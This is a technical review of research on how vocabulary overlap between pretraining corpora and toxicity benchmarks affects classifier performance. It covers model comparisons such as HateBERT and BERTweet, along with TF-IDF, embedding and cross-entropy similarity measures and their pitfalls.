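BERT can partly distinguish derogatory uses of slurs from other uses. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022) compares classifiers on Reddit comments containing slurs. It reports that BERT labelled 88% of the derogatory uses as derogatory, and only 10% of the uses that were neither derogatory nor reclaimed. But BERT also gave that label to 47% of reclaimed uses, in which people use a slur against their own group in a friendly or defiant way. With information about the subreddit, the Reddit community where the comment was posted,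 the best version of BERT reduced this to 40% and still caught 88% of the derogatory uses. Familiarity with a comment's words is not enough to fully separate insult from banter, because part of the difference depends on context outside the comment.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, looked at how toxic pretraining text changes the representation itself. Their starting point is that a model often stores a feature of a text as a direction in its internal space. There are more features than dimensions, so directions have to share room. The team measures how much a feature *i* shares with others as

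entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features *j*,

where vᵢ and vⱼ are arrows of length 1 pointing in the two features' directions. The result is 0 if a feature's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If toxicity is entangled with informality, for example, a classifier that learns to flag one will tend to flag the other, and friendly banter will suffer.

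Li and colleagues trained a tiny artificial model with 12 features in four dimensions. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell towards the average as the team added more data containing them. The team reasoned that a model with little toxic text in its corpus might represent toxicity poorly for the same reason.

Li and colleagues then pretrained versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They trained each version on the same amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, plus between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. To see how well the models represented toxicity, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's internal activations. They trained one probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads (components that combine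 information from different words), using human labels for 8,960 ToxiGen texts.

The probes were more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan text than on the one trained with none. The average difference was small, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points. The 4chan model also had more highly accurate heads. In a separate test, about 11 of the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the 4chan model's toxicity direction were toxic, compared with 6 for the other model.

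A further experiment suggests that toxicity had become easier to separate from everything else in the model trained with 4chan text. The team steered the models by pushing their activations away from toxicity as the models generated text. Weak steering reduced the average toxicity of continuations to ToxiGen prompts from 41.4 to 36.3 (out of 100) in the model trained without 4chan text, and from 49.5 to 16.3 in the model trained with 10% 4chan text. It did little damage to the second model's ability to predict ordinary text.

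Li and colleagues also prompted the models to classify ToxiGen texts as toxic or not, with four examples in each prompt. They report that the answers improved consistently as the share of 4chan text grew, but show the scores only in a chart. Better probe results would not guarantee this improvement, because a probe learns which activations to use from thousands of labelled texts, while a prompted model has to interpret the question, connect it to the information it has represented, and output "yes" or "no". A small model can represent the relevant information and still output "yes" for nearly every text. Fine-tuning also uses labelled examples to find the useful information, so probes are probably a better guide than prompts to how a fine-tuned classifier will perform.

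These results support the idea that exposure to toxic text improves a model's representation of toxicity. General improvement is an unlikely explanation, since scores on a broad knowledge test stayed between 31% and 33%. But the results provide less evidence about vocabulary overlap. ToxiGen's machine-written statements do not read much like 4chan posts, so the extra accuracy probably did not come mainly from shared slang. The gain might have been larger on a benchmark of forum comments, but the team did not test its probes on one.

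### Learning from labelled examples

Fine-tuning can teach a model words it did not learn in pretraining, if the labelled data contains them. If an insult occurs in one comment in a thousand, the chance that it is missing from *n* randomly chosen comments is 0.999ⁿ, which is 90% for 100 comments and 37% for 1,000. For the 7,896 training comments in BEEP! it is less than 0.1%. An insult that occurs in one comment in 20,000 would still be missing from a training set of that size about two times in three. Familiar vocabulary should therefore help most when there are few labelled comments, and with larger training sets it should help mainly with rare words.

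One way to check whether familiar vocabulary helps a toxicity classifier is to compare BERT with HateBERT, which Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) made by continuing BERT's pretraining on comments from Reddit communities that had been banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. They report that HateBERT outperformed BERT on all three datasets they tried, which covered offensive language, abusive language and hate speech.

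Wu, Bonneau and colleagues (2022), in *Dictionary-Assisted Supervised Contrastive Learning*, varied the number of labelled examples. They fine-tuned both models on AbusEval, a set of tweets labelled for abuse, and averaged ten runs at each size:

| Labelled tweets | BERT, macro-F1 | HateBERT, macro-F1 | BERT, average precision | HateBERT, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.293 | 0.513 | 0.233 | 0.303 |
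| 1,000 | 0.710 | 0.711 | 0.608 | 0.626 |
| All 13,240 | 0.767 | 0.768 | 0.703 | 0.695 |

With 100 examples HateBERT is far ahead of BERT, and with 1,000 the two are level on macro-F1. But with 100 examples, HateBERT scores only a little higher than a program that calls every tweet harmless, and BERT scores well below it. Such a program would get a macro-F1 of 0.442, since 178 of the 860 test tweets are abusive. Average precision, which would be about 0.207 for a random ranking, shows that HateBERT had started to learn something useful and BERT hardly had, though neither would have been much use to a moderator.

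Wu and colleagues mainly tested a way to give models extra information about words. They made a second copy of each training text and replaced every word from certain lists (such as positive words, negative words and pronouns for "us" and "them") with a common marker. Then they trained the model to give similar representations to texts with the same label. With 100 training examples, this raised BERT's macro-F1 from 0.293 to 0.427. The method also helped BERT at the two larger training-set sizes, but it did not help HateBERT at any size. HateBERT may have already learned from Reddit what the lists supplied, although scores with 100 examples varied widely from run to run.

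More labels probably shrink the benefit of familiar vocabulary, but there is no general number at which it vanishes. Even if HateBERT's advantage on AbusEval disappears by 1,000 tweets, familiar vocabulary could still help on BEEP!, which has nearly 8,000 training comments. HateBERT's overlap with AbusEval was only partial, because it was pretrained on Reddit comments and AbusEval consists of tweets. The Reddit corpus was also small, at about 1.5 million comments. In addition, Longpre and colleagues found differences that survived long fine-tuning.

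### Models pretrained on forums and tweets

If familiar vocabulary matters, BERTweet, which was pretrained on tweets, should do particularly well on benchmarks made of tweets. Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen's *BERTweet* reports that the model beat RoBERTa, which has a similar design, at labelling parts of speech, finding names and classifying text in tweets.

Masud and colleagues compared BERTweet with HateBERT and BERT on seven hate speech datasets. To their surprise BERTweet, which few people use for this purpose, did better than HateBERT, which Caselli and colleagues had built for it. One set of results gives the highest macro-F1 that each model reached when the team trained just one of its 12 layers and a classifier on top, with three random seeds per layer:

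| Dataset | Source of texts | BERT | HateBERT | BERTweet | BERTweet's lead over HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | Twitter | 0.806 | 0.813 | 0.810 | −0.003 |
| Davidson | Twitter | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.935 | 0.003 |
| Founta | Twitter | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.930 | 0.002 |
| OLID | Twitter | 0.802 | 0.806 | 0.817 | 0.011 |
| HateXplain | Twitter and Gab | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.770 | 0.004 |
| DynaHate | people writing for the dataset | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.783 | 0.013 |
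| ToxiGen | a language model | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.827 | 0.011 |

Masud and colleagues suggest that BERTweet may have learned the syntax of short texts and offensive language from Twitter, since most of the datasets consist of tweets or similarly short texts. But BERTweet's lead averages 0.003 on the four datasets taken only from Twitter and 0.012 on DynaHate and ToxiGen, which contain no tweets from users, so the scores don't suggest that Twitter vocabulary is the main reason. Familiarity with short texts would fit this pattern better, as would BERTweet simply being a stronger model.

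Chance may also have played a part. In another experiment, Masud and colleagues changed only the random seeds of a frozen BERT and its classifier, and the macro-F1 on OLID ranged from 0.647 to 0.731. The setup differed from the one used for the table, but that range is several times larger than any lead in the table. Plain BERT was also close behind the specialised models on most datasets, and sometimes beat them when paired with a more complex classifier.

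BERTweet's pretraining corpus may include some of the benchmark tweets, since nearly all of it dates from January 2012 to August 2019 and researchers had collected all four Twitter datasets by June 2019. If so, BERTweet benefited surprisingly little from the overlap.

With prompting alone, OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2022, was better than GPT-3 at detecting hate speech in ETHOS, a set of YouTube and Reddit comments. OPT's developers similarly speculated that the unmoderated social media discussions in its pretraining corpus had helped. According to Longpre and colleagues, the corpus combined the Pile with social media data from Reddit. But OPT's developers did not train a version without Reddit for comparison. They also noted that they had used GPT-3 through OpenAI's online service, where added safety controls might have affected its answers.

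Comparisons like these cannot isolate the effect of vocabulary, because finished models differ in too many other ways. BERTweet was trained with RoBERTa's procedure, on hundreds of times as many posts as were used in HateBERT's extra pretraining. Different companies trained OPT and GPT-3 on different corpora. KcBERT-Large, which scored highest on BEEP!, was also much larger than its main rival. Any of these differences could raise a toxicity benchmark score even without shared vocabulary.

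HateBERT and BERT make a better comparison because they share the same size, design and starting point. However, HateBERT had more training in total, and its training text from banned communities differed in much more than vocabulary. The comments were short, informal and hostile, and dealt with particular topics and targets. The 4chan and toxicity-filtering experiments control the model's design but have the same limitation, because adding or removing forum text changes vocabulary, style, topics and hostility together.

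To isolate the effect of vocabulary, researchers could pretrain two copies of a model on the same forum comments, one on the original text and the other on a version with the slang insults replaced by standard ones. They could then fine-tune both copies on identical labelled data and compare their scores on a benchmark that uses the slang. None of the experiments on HateBERT, BERTweet, OPT, 4chan text or toxicity filters included this comparison.

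## Measuring overlap with TF-IDF cosine similarity on sampled corpora

Researchers need to measure how much vocabulary a corpus and a benchmark share before they can find out whether the overlap raises scores. Yang and colleagues used TF-IDF cosine similarity, a standard way to compare texts by their words, on random samples of two pretraining corpora. The method takes little computation and is easy to repeat. But the average they calculated depends mainly on common words rather than rare slang, and seemingly minor choices, such as how to split a text into words, can change it a great deal.

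### The formulas

TF-IDF is short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It gives every word in a text a weight:

tf(t, d) = the number of times word t occurs in text d

idf(t) = log(n / df(t))

weight of t in d = tf(t, d) × idf(t)

Here n is the number of texts in a collection, and df(t) is the number that contain t. In a collection of 1,000 comments, a word that occurs in 500 of them has an idf of log 2, or 0.69, and a word that occurs in 10 has an idf of log 100, or 4.61. A shared rare word therefore counts for more than a shared common one.

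Programs use slightly different versions of idf. The default in scikit-learn, a popular Python tool, is log[(1 + n) / (1 + df(t))] + 1, according to its documentation page *sklearn.feature_extraction.text.TfidfTransformer*. Adding 1 to the denominator prevents division by zero if no text contains the word. Adding 1 at the end gives a word that occurs in every text a weight of 1, instead of the 0 it gets from the simpler formula. Yang and colleagues do not say which version they used.

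The weights turn a text into a vector, a list with one number for each word in the dictionary. Most of the numbers are zero, because a comment contains only a few of the dictionary's words. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies the two texts' weights for each word and adds up the results. |a| is the length of vector a, the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

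Suppose the dictionary has only four words, with an idf of 1 for "actor" and "lol" and 2 for "idiot" and "treaty":

| | actor | lol | idiot | treaty | Length of vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot actor lol" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | √6 |
| "lol idiot" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | √5 |
| "actor treaty" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | √5 |

The first text's cosine with "lol idiot" is (1×1 + 2×2) / (√6 × √5) = 5 / √30, or 0.91. Its cosine with "actor treaty" is 1 / √30, or 0.18. Both share vocabulary with the first text, but only "lol idiot" shares its heavily weighted word.

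The method ignores word order, so "lol idiot" and "idiot lol" have a cosine of 1. It also ignores the overall size of the counts. *Cosine Measure*, a reference page on document similarity, explains that multiplying a vector by a positive number leaves its cosines unchanged. The comments "lol" and "lol lol lol" therefore also have a cosine of 1. So a cosine of 1 doesn't prove copying, especially between very short comments.

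### What Yang and colleagues measured

Yang and colleagues wanted to know how close the pretraining corpora of KcBERT and SoongsilBERT were to the two test sets, BEEP! dev and APEACH. They took four steps:

1. They built a dictionary of all the words, separated by spaces, in the two corpora and the two test sets.
2. They drew a random 1% of each corpus, to keep the amount of computation manageable.
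3. They calculated the average cosine between each sample and each test set, which gave four scores.
4. They divided all four scores by the largest.

They report that the two corpora differ greatly in their similarity to BEEP! dev and less in their similarity to APEACH. Their argument implies that KcBERT's corpus was closer to BEEP! than the other corpus was. They conclude that APEACH is less sensitive to overlap with a model's pretraining corpus. The paper's text describes the gaps only in words, and the online repository lists F1 scores but no similarities.

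Dividing by the largest score hides how similar the texts were in the first place. These invented scores show the problem:

| | KcBERT corpus and BEEP! dev | SoongsilBERT corpus and BEEP! dev | KcBERT corpus and APEACH | SoongsilBERT corpus and APEACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low similarity | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.0075 |
| High similarity | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Either row, divided by its largest score | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 |

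Both rows end up with the same four numbers, although the texts behind the first row have almost nothing in common.

The size of the gaps can also mislead. In the bottom row, the similarity of KcBERT's corpus to both test sets is one-third higher than that of SoongsilBERT's, but the gap between the corpora is 0.25 on BEEP! dev and half that on APEACH. The gap is smaller on APEACH only because both corpora are less similar to it. Yang and colleagues discuss only the gaps. Comparing the ratios would have avoided this problem, since dividing by the maximum does not change them.

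The choice of corpora limits the result as well. SoongsilBERT's corpus includes KcBERT's comments, plus other text. If a share p of its texts are those comments, its average similarity to a benchmark is

p × (average for the comments) + (1 − p) × (average for the other text).

Half of SoongsilBERT's corpus is comments, which average 0.020, and half is other text, which averages 0.010, so the whole corpus scores 0.015. That is a quarter lower than KcBERT's corpus, even though both models trained on the same comments. Adding other text can lower a corpus's average without removing any of the benchmark's vocabulary. This might be why the two models' F1 scores on BEEP! dev were nearly equal despite the large gap in similarity.

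Yang and colleagues did not measure the corpus of KoELECTRA, KcBERT-Large's main rival, although that was the most important one to compare with KcBERT's.

### Averaging without comparing every pair

Computing the average cosine similarity does not require comparing individual pairs of texts. Comparing each of the 86.2 million texts in Hugging Face's copy of the KcBERT corpus with every comment in BEEP! dev would take about 41 billion cosine calculations, and comparing them with every sentence in APEACH would take about 325 billion.

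Divide each text's vector by its own length, so that every vector has length 1. The cosine of two texts is then just their dot product. Call the benchmark's vectors u₁ to u_N and the corpus's vectors v₁ to v_M. The average over all pairs is

(1 / NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ · vⱼ = [(1 / N) Σᵢ uᵢ] · [(1 / M) Σⱼ vⱼ].

The average cosine equals the dot product of the two sets' average vectors, for the same reason that (a + b)(c + d) equals ac + ad + bc + bd. In the toy example, the cosines 0.91 and 0.18 average 0.55, and the dot product of the "idiot actor lol" vector with the average of the other two vectors is also 0.55.

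A program can therefore compute the average by reading the corpus once, adding each text's vector to a running total and dividing by the number of texts. If the idf weights come from the corpus itself rather than being fixed in advance, the program needs one earlier pass to count words. KcBERT's corpus is only about 12 GB, so computing the average didn't require sampling in either case.

This shortcut gives a single average for the whole corpus, so it cannot rank individual documents to choose training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which ranks documents for that purpose, also describes comparing every pretraining document with every benchmark example as impractical, and uses a small classifier to predict the scores instead.

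An average cosine is also nearly useless for finding copies. Adding all 471 comments in BEEP! dev to KcBERT's corpus would raise the average by at most 0.0000055, even if each copy had a cosine of 1 with every comment in the benchmark.

To look for near-copies, researchers can compute each benchmark text's highest cosine similarity with any text in the corpus. A benchmark text with an exact copy in the corpus scores 1. This search requires the full corpus, because a 1% sample would contain only about five of the 471 copies. The score also tends to rise with corpus size, since more texts provide more chances of a close match, so a fair comparison of vocabulary would need equal numbers of texts from each corpus.

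### Sampling error

Some corpora are too large to read in full, or their owners release only a part. A 1% sample will then miss many rare words. If a word occurs in k texts and each text has a 1% chance of being in the sample, the chance that the sample misses the word is 0.99ᵏ:

| Texts that contain the word | Chance that a 1% sample misses it |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 0.05 |
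| 1,000 | less than 0.0001 |

A word that occurs in 100 texts in KcBERT's corpus appears in about one of every 860,000 texts. New slang and unusual misspellings of insults could easily be that rare.

The effect of a missing word depends on how researchers combine the texts. Suppose a corpus consists of two comments, "lol" and "idiot". Joined into one text, they have a cosine of 0.91 with "idiot actor lol", as before. If a 50% sample keeps only "lol", the cosine falls to 1 / √6, or 0.41, because "idiot" in the benchmark text no longer has a match in the sample.

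Sampling distorts an average over separate comments less. "lol" scores 0.41 and "idiot" scores 0.82, so the average for the full corpus is 0.61. A sample of one comment gives either 0.41 or 0.82. Both are wrong, but the errors cancel out over many samples. The same holds for 1% samples of a large corpus when the weights are fixed, because some samples miss a rare word and others overrepresent it. The errors don't cancel out for nearest-match scores, because leaving texts out can lower them but never raise them.

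With 862,000 comments in the sample, the error in their average similarity to the benchmark should be small. If the standard deviation across comments were twice the average, the standard error would be 2 / √862,000, or about 0.2% of the average.

The 471 comments in BEEP! dev are probably a larger source of error. If the standard deviation of their similarity to the corpus is half the mean, the standard error is 0.5 / √471, or 2.3% of the mean. This error matters if researchers want to draw conclusions about news comments in general rather than these 471.

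An interval that covers both kinds of error is therefore worth reporting. Researchers can draw perhaps 20 samples of the corpus and see how much the score varies. For the benchmark, they can draw 471 comments at random from the original 471, allowing repeats, recalculate the average, and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of those averages gives an approximate 95% interval. To compare two corpora, they should use the same redrawn comments for both and report an interval for the difference. Yang and colleagues do not mention repeat samples or an interval.

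### Choices that change the result

An interval of this kind covers only chance. Decisions about how to prepare the texts can have much larger effects.

Splitting text at spaces leaves punctuation attached to words, so "idiot!" and "idiot" count as different words. If each of these has a weight of 2 and every other word has a weight of 1, adding an exclamation mark to "lol idiot" reduces its cosine similarity with "idiot actor lol" from 0.91 to 0.18.

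Splitting at spaces causes more trouble in Korean, where writers attach grammatical particles to nouns. The method treats *baeu* ("actor"), its subject form *baeuga* and its object form *baeureul* as three unrelated words. People also tend to leave out particles and spaces in casual comments, so two sets of texts that differ in style can seem to differ in vocabulary. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by separating the particles with a Korean language tool, or by counting short sequences of characters instead of words.

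The cleaning code for the KcBERT corpus, reproduced on Hugging Face, deletes web addresses and shortens runs of a repeated character to two. Korean commenters often type the letter ㅋ several times to show laughter. The code shortens ㅋㅋㅋㅋㅋ to ㅋㅋ, which no longer matches ㅋㅋㅋㅋㅋ in an uncleaned benchmark. Yang and colleagues do not say whether they cleaned the test sets the same way.

The pretraining sample and the benchmark need the same text normalization rules. Merging every spelling of an insult gives a better measure of shared words, but it would hide any advantage a model might have from seeing a particular misspelling thousands of times. It therefore makes sense to report the cosine similarity with and without merging.

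Longer texts tend to have higher cosine similarities because they usually contain more different words, and so have more chances to share some. Repeating a text does not change its cosines. In a language with 1,000 equally common and equally weighted words, two texts containing m₁ and m₂ different words chosen at random have an average cosine of √(m₁m₂) / 1,000. This average is 0.005 for two five-word texts, but 0.016 for a five-word text and a 50-word text. A corpus of 50-word documents would therefore have about three times the average cosine with a benchmark of five-word comments that a corpus of five-word comments would, even though both corpora use the same vocabulary.

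Cutting long documents into pieces about as long as the benchmark's texts removes most of this effect. Yang and colleagues do not say how they divided SoongsilBERT's corpus into texts.

TF-IDF gives common words lower weights, but they can still dominate the average similarity over all pairs. If a word occurs once in a share p of the texts on each side, it contributes roughly (p × idf)² to the average, ignoring differences in text length. By this formula, a word that occurs in one text in 10 contributes as much as 62,500 words that each occur in one text in 10,000. With scikit-learn's default idf formula, it contributes as much as about 105,000 such words.

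In *UNIDETOX*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) list the 100 words with the highest TF-IDF scores in each of two sets of text generated by GPT-2, one of which they designed to make other models less toxic. Seven words are in the top ten on both lists: "said", "new", "one", "would", "first", "also" and "us". Neither list contains "the" or "of", so they presumably removed the most common words beforehand.

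Rare slang barely affects the average TF-IDF vector, which is a serious weakness for the study of toxicity benchmarks because overlap in rare slang should help a classifier most. Two sets of informal comments could score as similar because both are full of "really" and "lol", even if they use quite different insults. Researchers can check for this by listing how much each word contributes to the dot product of the two average vectors.

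A word's idf depends on the collection used to compute it. "Treaty" is rare in celebrity news but common in political news. If the toy weights came from political news, "treaty" might have a weight of 1 and "actor" a weight of 2. The first text's cosine with "actor treaty" would then rise from 0.18 to 0.60, and its cosine with "lol idiot" would fall from 0.91 to 0.75.

*Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (2026) shows how much the source of TF-IDF weights can matter. It reports a TF-IDF model's success rate on several subjects in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers. When the weights came from 100,000 Wikipedia records instead of 100,000 records on the subject itself, the success rate fell from 0.43 to 0.14 in biology but rose from 0.15 to 0.35 in the social sciences. The task was not to measure overlap, so these figures do not predict which way a similarity score would move.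 They suggest that researchers should take weights from one fixed collection for every comparison, then repeat the calculation with weights from another.

One response to the problem of common words is to count only toxic terms. Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026) did this in *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* with chat messages from the online game World of Tanks. The messages typically had two to four tokens, so with a dictionary of about 30,000 words, nearly every entry in a vector was zero and few messages shared any words.

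The team used a language model to write more examples of rare classes, such as threats and extremism. To check that the new messages were realistic, the team first converted disguised spellings, for example by changing "1" to "i" and "$" to "s". It then picked out terms that were at least five times as frequent in one class as in the whole dataset. Using only these terms, it calculated the cosine similarity between each new message and the most similar real one. It rejected messages with low scores as unrealistic and those with very high scores as near-copies.

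A restricted dictionary would make a measure of overlap more relevant to insults, but it ignores all other words. If "idiot" is the only listed word, any two texts containing it have a cosine of 1, including "idiot actor lol" and "lol idiot". "Actor treaty" has no listed words, so its vector has a length of zero and the cosine is undefined. In a typical benchmark, this would happen to many harmless comments and to insults that use only ordinary words. Guragain and colleagues used the method to filter new training messages, not to compare corpora. An overlap score from a restricted dictionary is best reported alongside the full-dictionary score and the share of texts that have no listed words.

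### Comparing meanings instead of words

"What a fool" and "he is an idiot" have no words in common, so their TF-IDF cosine is 0. Sentence embeddings can show that they are related. A neural network turns each text into a vector of a few hundred numbers, trained so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine formula is the same as for TF-IDF.

This makes embeddings useful for finding paraphrases, but they can give high scores to any two texts on the same subject. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, encountered this when they searched public training data for benchmark questions. They looked for exact copies, for long passages in common and for embedding cosines above a threshold of about 0.75 to 0.8. They then used a language model to check whether the embedding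 matches were genuine. The table gives the share of each benchmark that each method flagged:

| Training data | Benchmark | Exact copies | Long passages in common | Embedding match | Embedding match after check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | CyberMetric-500 (cybersecurity) | 0% | 0% | 28% | 0.6% |
| Tülu 3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 0.15% | 83% | 4.4% |
| Primus-Reasoning | CTIBench-RCM (cybersecurity) | 83% | 79% | 92% | 75% |

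Primus-Reasoning's developers built it partly from CTIBench questions, so the high figures in the last row are correct, and the embeddings found the copied questions. But nearly all the matches in Tülu 3 were false positives. In one pair with a cosine above 0.75, the benchmark question was about the security risk of comparing two strings with "==", and the training text was a question about the difference between "==" and "===" in JavaScript. Weerawardhena and colleagues suggest that the embeddings may match texts that share technical vocabulary but not content.

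The same thing could easily happen with toxicity. A hateful post about immigrants and a news report about immigration may have a high cosine similarity because of their subject, even if the report contains none of the slang in the post. Thresholds also depend on the embedding model, so a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing across models.

Embeddings and word lists can give different results for which hate speech datasets are similar. Shahi and Majchrzak (2024), in *Hate Speech Detection Using Cross-Platform Social Media Data In English and German*, compared their own set of 1,892 English YouTube comments with six existing datasets. They measured similarity by the cosine of sentence embeddings and, separately, by the share of hate words two datasets had in common. They also fine-tuned BERT on the YouTube comments plus each dataset in turn, and tested it on YouTube comments they had held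 back. Without the additional datasets, F1 was 0.64.

| Added dataset | Embedding cosine with YouTube set | Hate words in common | F1 after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab posts | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Waseem tweets | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Basile tweets | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Mandl tweets | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Davidson tweets | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

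The Davidson tweets rank last by embedding cosine but third by hate words. Shahi and Majchrzak conclude that adding data with similar content improves the classifier, but adding the Wikipedia comments lowered F1 by 0.10, even though they rank second by embedding cosine and first by hate words. The datasets also differ in size and in how they define hate speech, and Shahi and Majchrzak tested fine-tuning data rather than pretraining data.

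Similarity measures also give conflicting results outside hate speech. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) tried five other measures, including divergences between word frequencies, and found that they gave different results for which of three specialised collections was closest to the Dolma corpus. For measuring shared vocabulary, TF-IDF at least lets researchers see which words produced a score. Embedding cosine is more useful as an additional check for paraphrases.

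### A procedure for comparing two corpora

The pseudocode below compares corpora A and B with one benchmark. It reports undivided scores and reads each corpus once. If a corpus is too large to read in full, researchers can run the whole procedure on each of 20 random samples.

```
weights = idf values from one fixed reference collection
prepare = the same cleaning, word splitting and maximum length for all texts

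function unit(text):
    v = word counts of prepare(text) × weights
    if |v| = 0: return the zero vector
    return v / |v|

function average(texts):
    total = zero vector; count = 0
    for each text in texts:
        total = total + unit(text)
        count = count + 1
    return total / count

a = average(corpus A)
b = average(corpus B)

for each benchmark text i:
    scoreA[i] = unit(i) · a
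    scoreB[i] = unit(i) · b

print mean(scoreA), mean(scoreB), mean(scoreA) / mean(scoreB)
print the words that contribute most to average(benchmark) · a
print the words that contribute most to average(benchmark) · b

repeat 1,000 times:
    draw as many benchmark texts as there are, allowing repeats
    record mean(scoreA) − mean(scoreB) for the texts drawn
print the middle 95% of the recorded differences
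```

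## Word-frequency distance and whether it predicts scores

TF-IDF cosine similarity compares individual texts. Researchers can also pool all the text in the pretraining data and in the benchmark, then compare how often each word occurs in the two. The best-supported measure for this is unigram cross-entropy. Kim and colleagues pretrained models on different corpora and found that models almost always scored higher on a benchmark when their corpus was closer to it by this measure. But *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) found that similarity to the pretraining data mostly failed to predict scores.

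The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Kim and colleagues changed the corpus and kept the benchmark the same, while Yauney and colleagues mainly compared different benchmarks. Neither group tested a toxicity classifier.

### Five measures

Two of the measures only consider whether a word occurs at all:

vocabulary coverage = distinct benchmark words that occur in the corpus / all distinct benchmark words

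Jaccard similarity = distinct words that occur in both / distinct words that occur in either

The other three use frequencies. Let Q(w) be the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) the share of the corpus's words that are w. Then

Kullback–Leibler divergence: KL(Q, P) = Σ Q(w) log₂ [Q(w) / P(w)]

Jensen–Shannon divergence: JS(Q, P) = ½ KL(Q, M) + ½ KL(P, M), where M is the average of Q and P

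unigram cross-entropy: H(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

"Unigram" means a single word. A word's surprisal, in bits, is −log₂ P(w). It is 1 for a word that makes up half the corpus, 2 for a quarter and about 10 for one word in a thousand. Cross-entropy is the average surprisal of the benchmark's words. If cross-entropy is one bit lower for one corpus than for another, the benchmark's words are twice as frequent in the first corpus, by geometric mean.

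Suppose a benchmark and two corpora contain only the words "lol" and "idiot":

| | Benchmark | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "lol" | 50% | 75% | 93.75% |
| Share of "idiot" | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Vocabulary coverage | | 100% | 100% |
| Jaccard similarity | | 1 | 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence (bits) | | 0.21 | 1.05 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Unigram cross-entropy (bits) | | 1.21 | 2.05 |

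For corpus B, "lol" takes 0.09 bits to encode and "idiot" takes 4, so the average is 2.05 bits. Both corpora have perfect coverage and Jaccard similarity, even though "idiot" is four times as frequent in A.

Cross-entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence plus the benchmark's own entropy, −Σ Q(w) log₂ Q(w), which is 1 bit here. The entropy does not depend on the corpus, so both measures rank corpora in the same order for a given benchmark. But entropy differs between benchmarks, by up to 1.86 bits among those Kim and colleagues used. Cross-entropies of 11.2 bits on one benchmark and 11.6 on another therefore do not show which benchmark is closer to the corpus.

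Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on direction. Between the benchmark and corpus B, it is 1.05 bits one way and 0.66 bits the other. Both it and cross-entropy become infinite if a benchmark word never occurs in the corpus. Kim and colleagues avoid this by treating each missing word as if it had occurred once. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and always lies between 0 and 1 bit, which makes it convenient for comparing two corpora.

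Jaccard similarity has a different problem when one vocabulary is much larger than the other. If a benchmark has 5,000 distinct words and all of them occur in a corpus with a million distinct words, the similarity is only 0.005. In *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025) compared three datasets of sarcasm and hate speech, limiting the calculation to the 1,000 most common words and word pairs in a random sample of each.

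### Why frequency matters more than coverage

Pretraining corpora contain billions of words, so they include almost every word in a benchmark. Kim and colleagues compared the words in seven benchmarks with 5% samples of two web corpora, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. The DCLM sample contained 96% of the benchmarks' distinct words, and the FineWeb-Edu sample contained 94%. The missing words made up less than 0.05% of the benchmarks' text and less than 0.14% of the cross-entropy. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on four of the seven benchmarks, despite its slightly lower coverage.

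A small set of common words makes up most of any English text. Chung and Kim (2025) found in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* that the 2,500 most common words in FineWeb-Edu accounted for 72% to 78% of the text in four benchmarks. Every large English corpus contains these words, so corpora can differ only in how often the words appear.

Cross-entropy gives more weight to common words, which is a drawback for studying toxicity. If a slang insult makes up 0.1% of a benchmark's words and is eight times as frequent in one corpus as in another, it changes the cross-entropy by only 0.003 bits. Still, rare words have more influence than in an average TF-IDF cosine. For the same frequency ratio between corpora, a word that is 1,000 times as common in the benchmark has 1,000 times as much influence on the cross-entropy. In the earlier TF-IDF example, the more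 common word had 62,500 times as much influence. Kim and colleagues suggest restricting cross-entropy to words characteristic of a benchmark, but have not tried it.

Sampling is less of a problem. For DCLM and the same seven benchmarks, a 1% sample gave a cross-entropy of 11.165 bits and a 5% sample gave 11.167. Converting the text to lower case reduced the values by about 0.3 bits but hardly changed the gap between DCLM and FineWeb-Edu.

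### Training the same model on different corpora

Kim and colleagues trained models of about 400 million, 1.33 billion and 3.36 billion parameters from scratch. They used four corpora: FineWeb-Edu, which favours educational web pages; DCLM; the older C4; and OpenWebText, which was large enough only for the smallest model. Models of the same size had the same design and training settings and were trained on the same amount of text.

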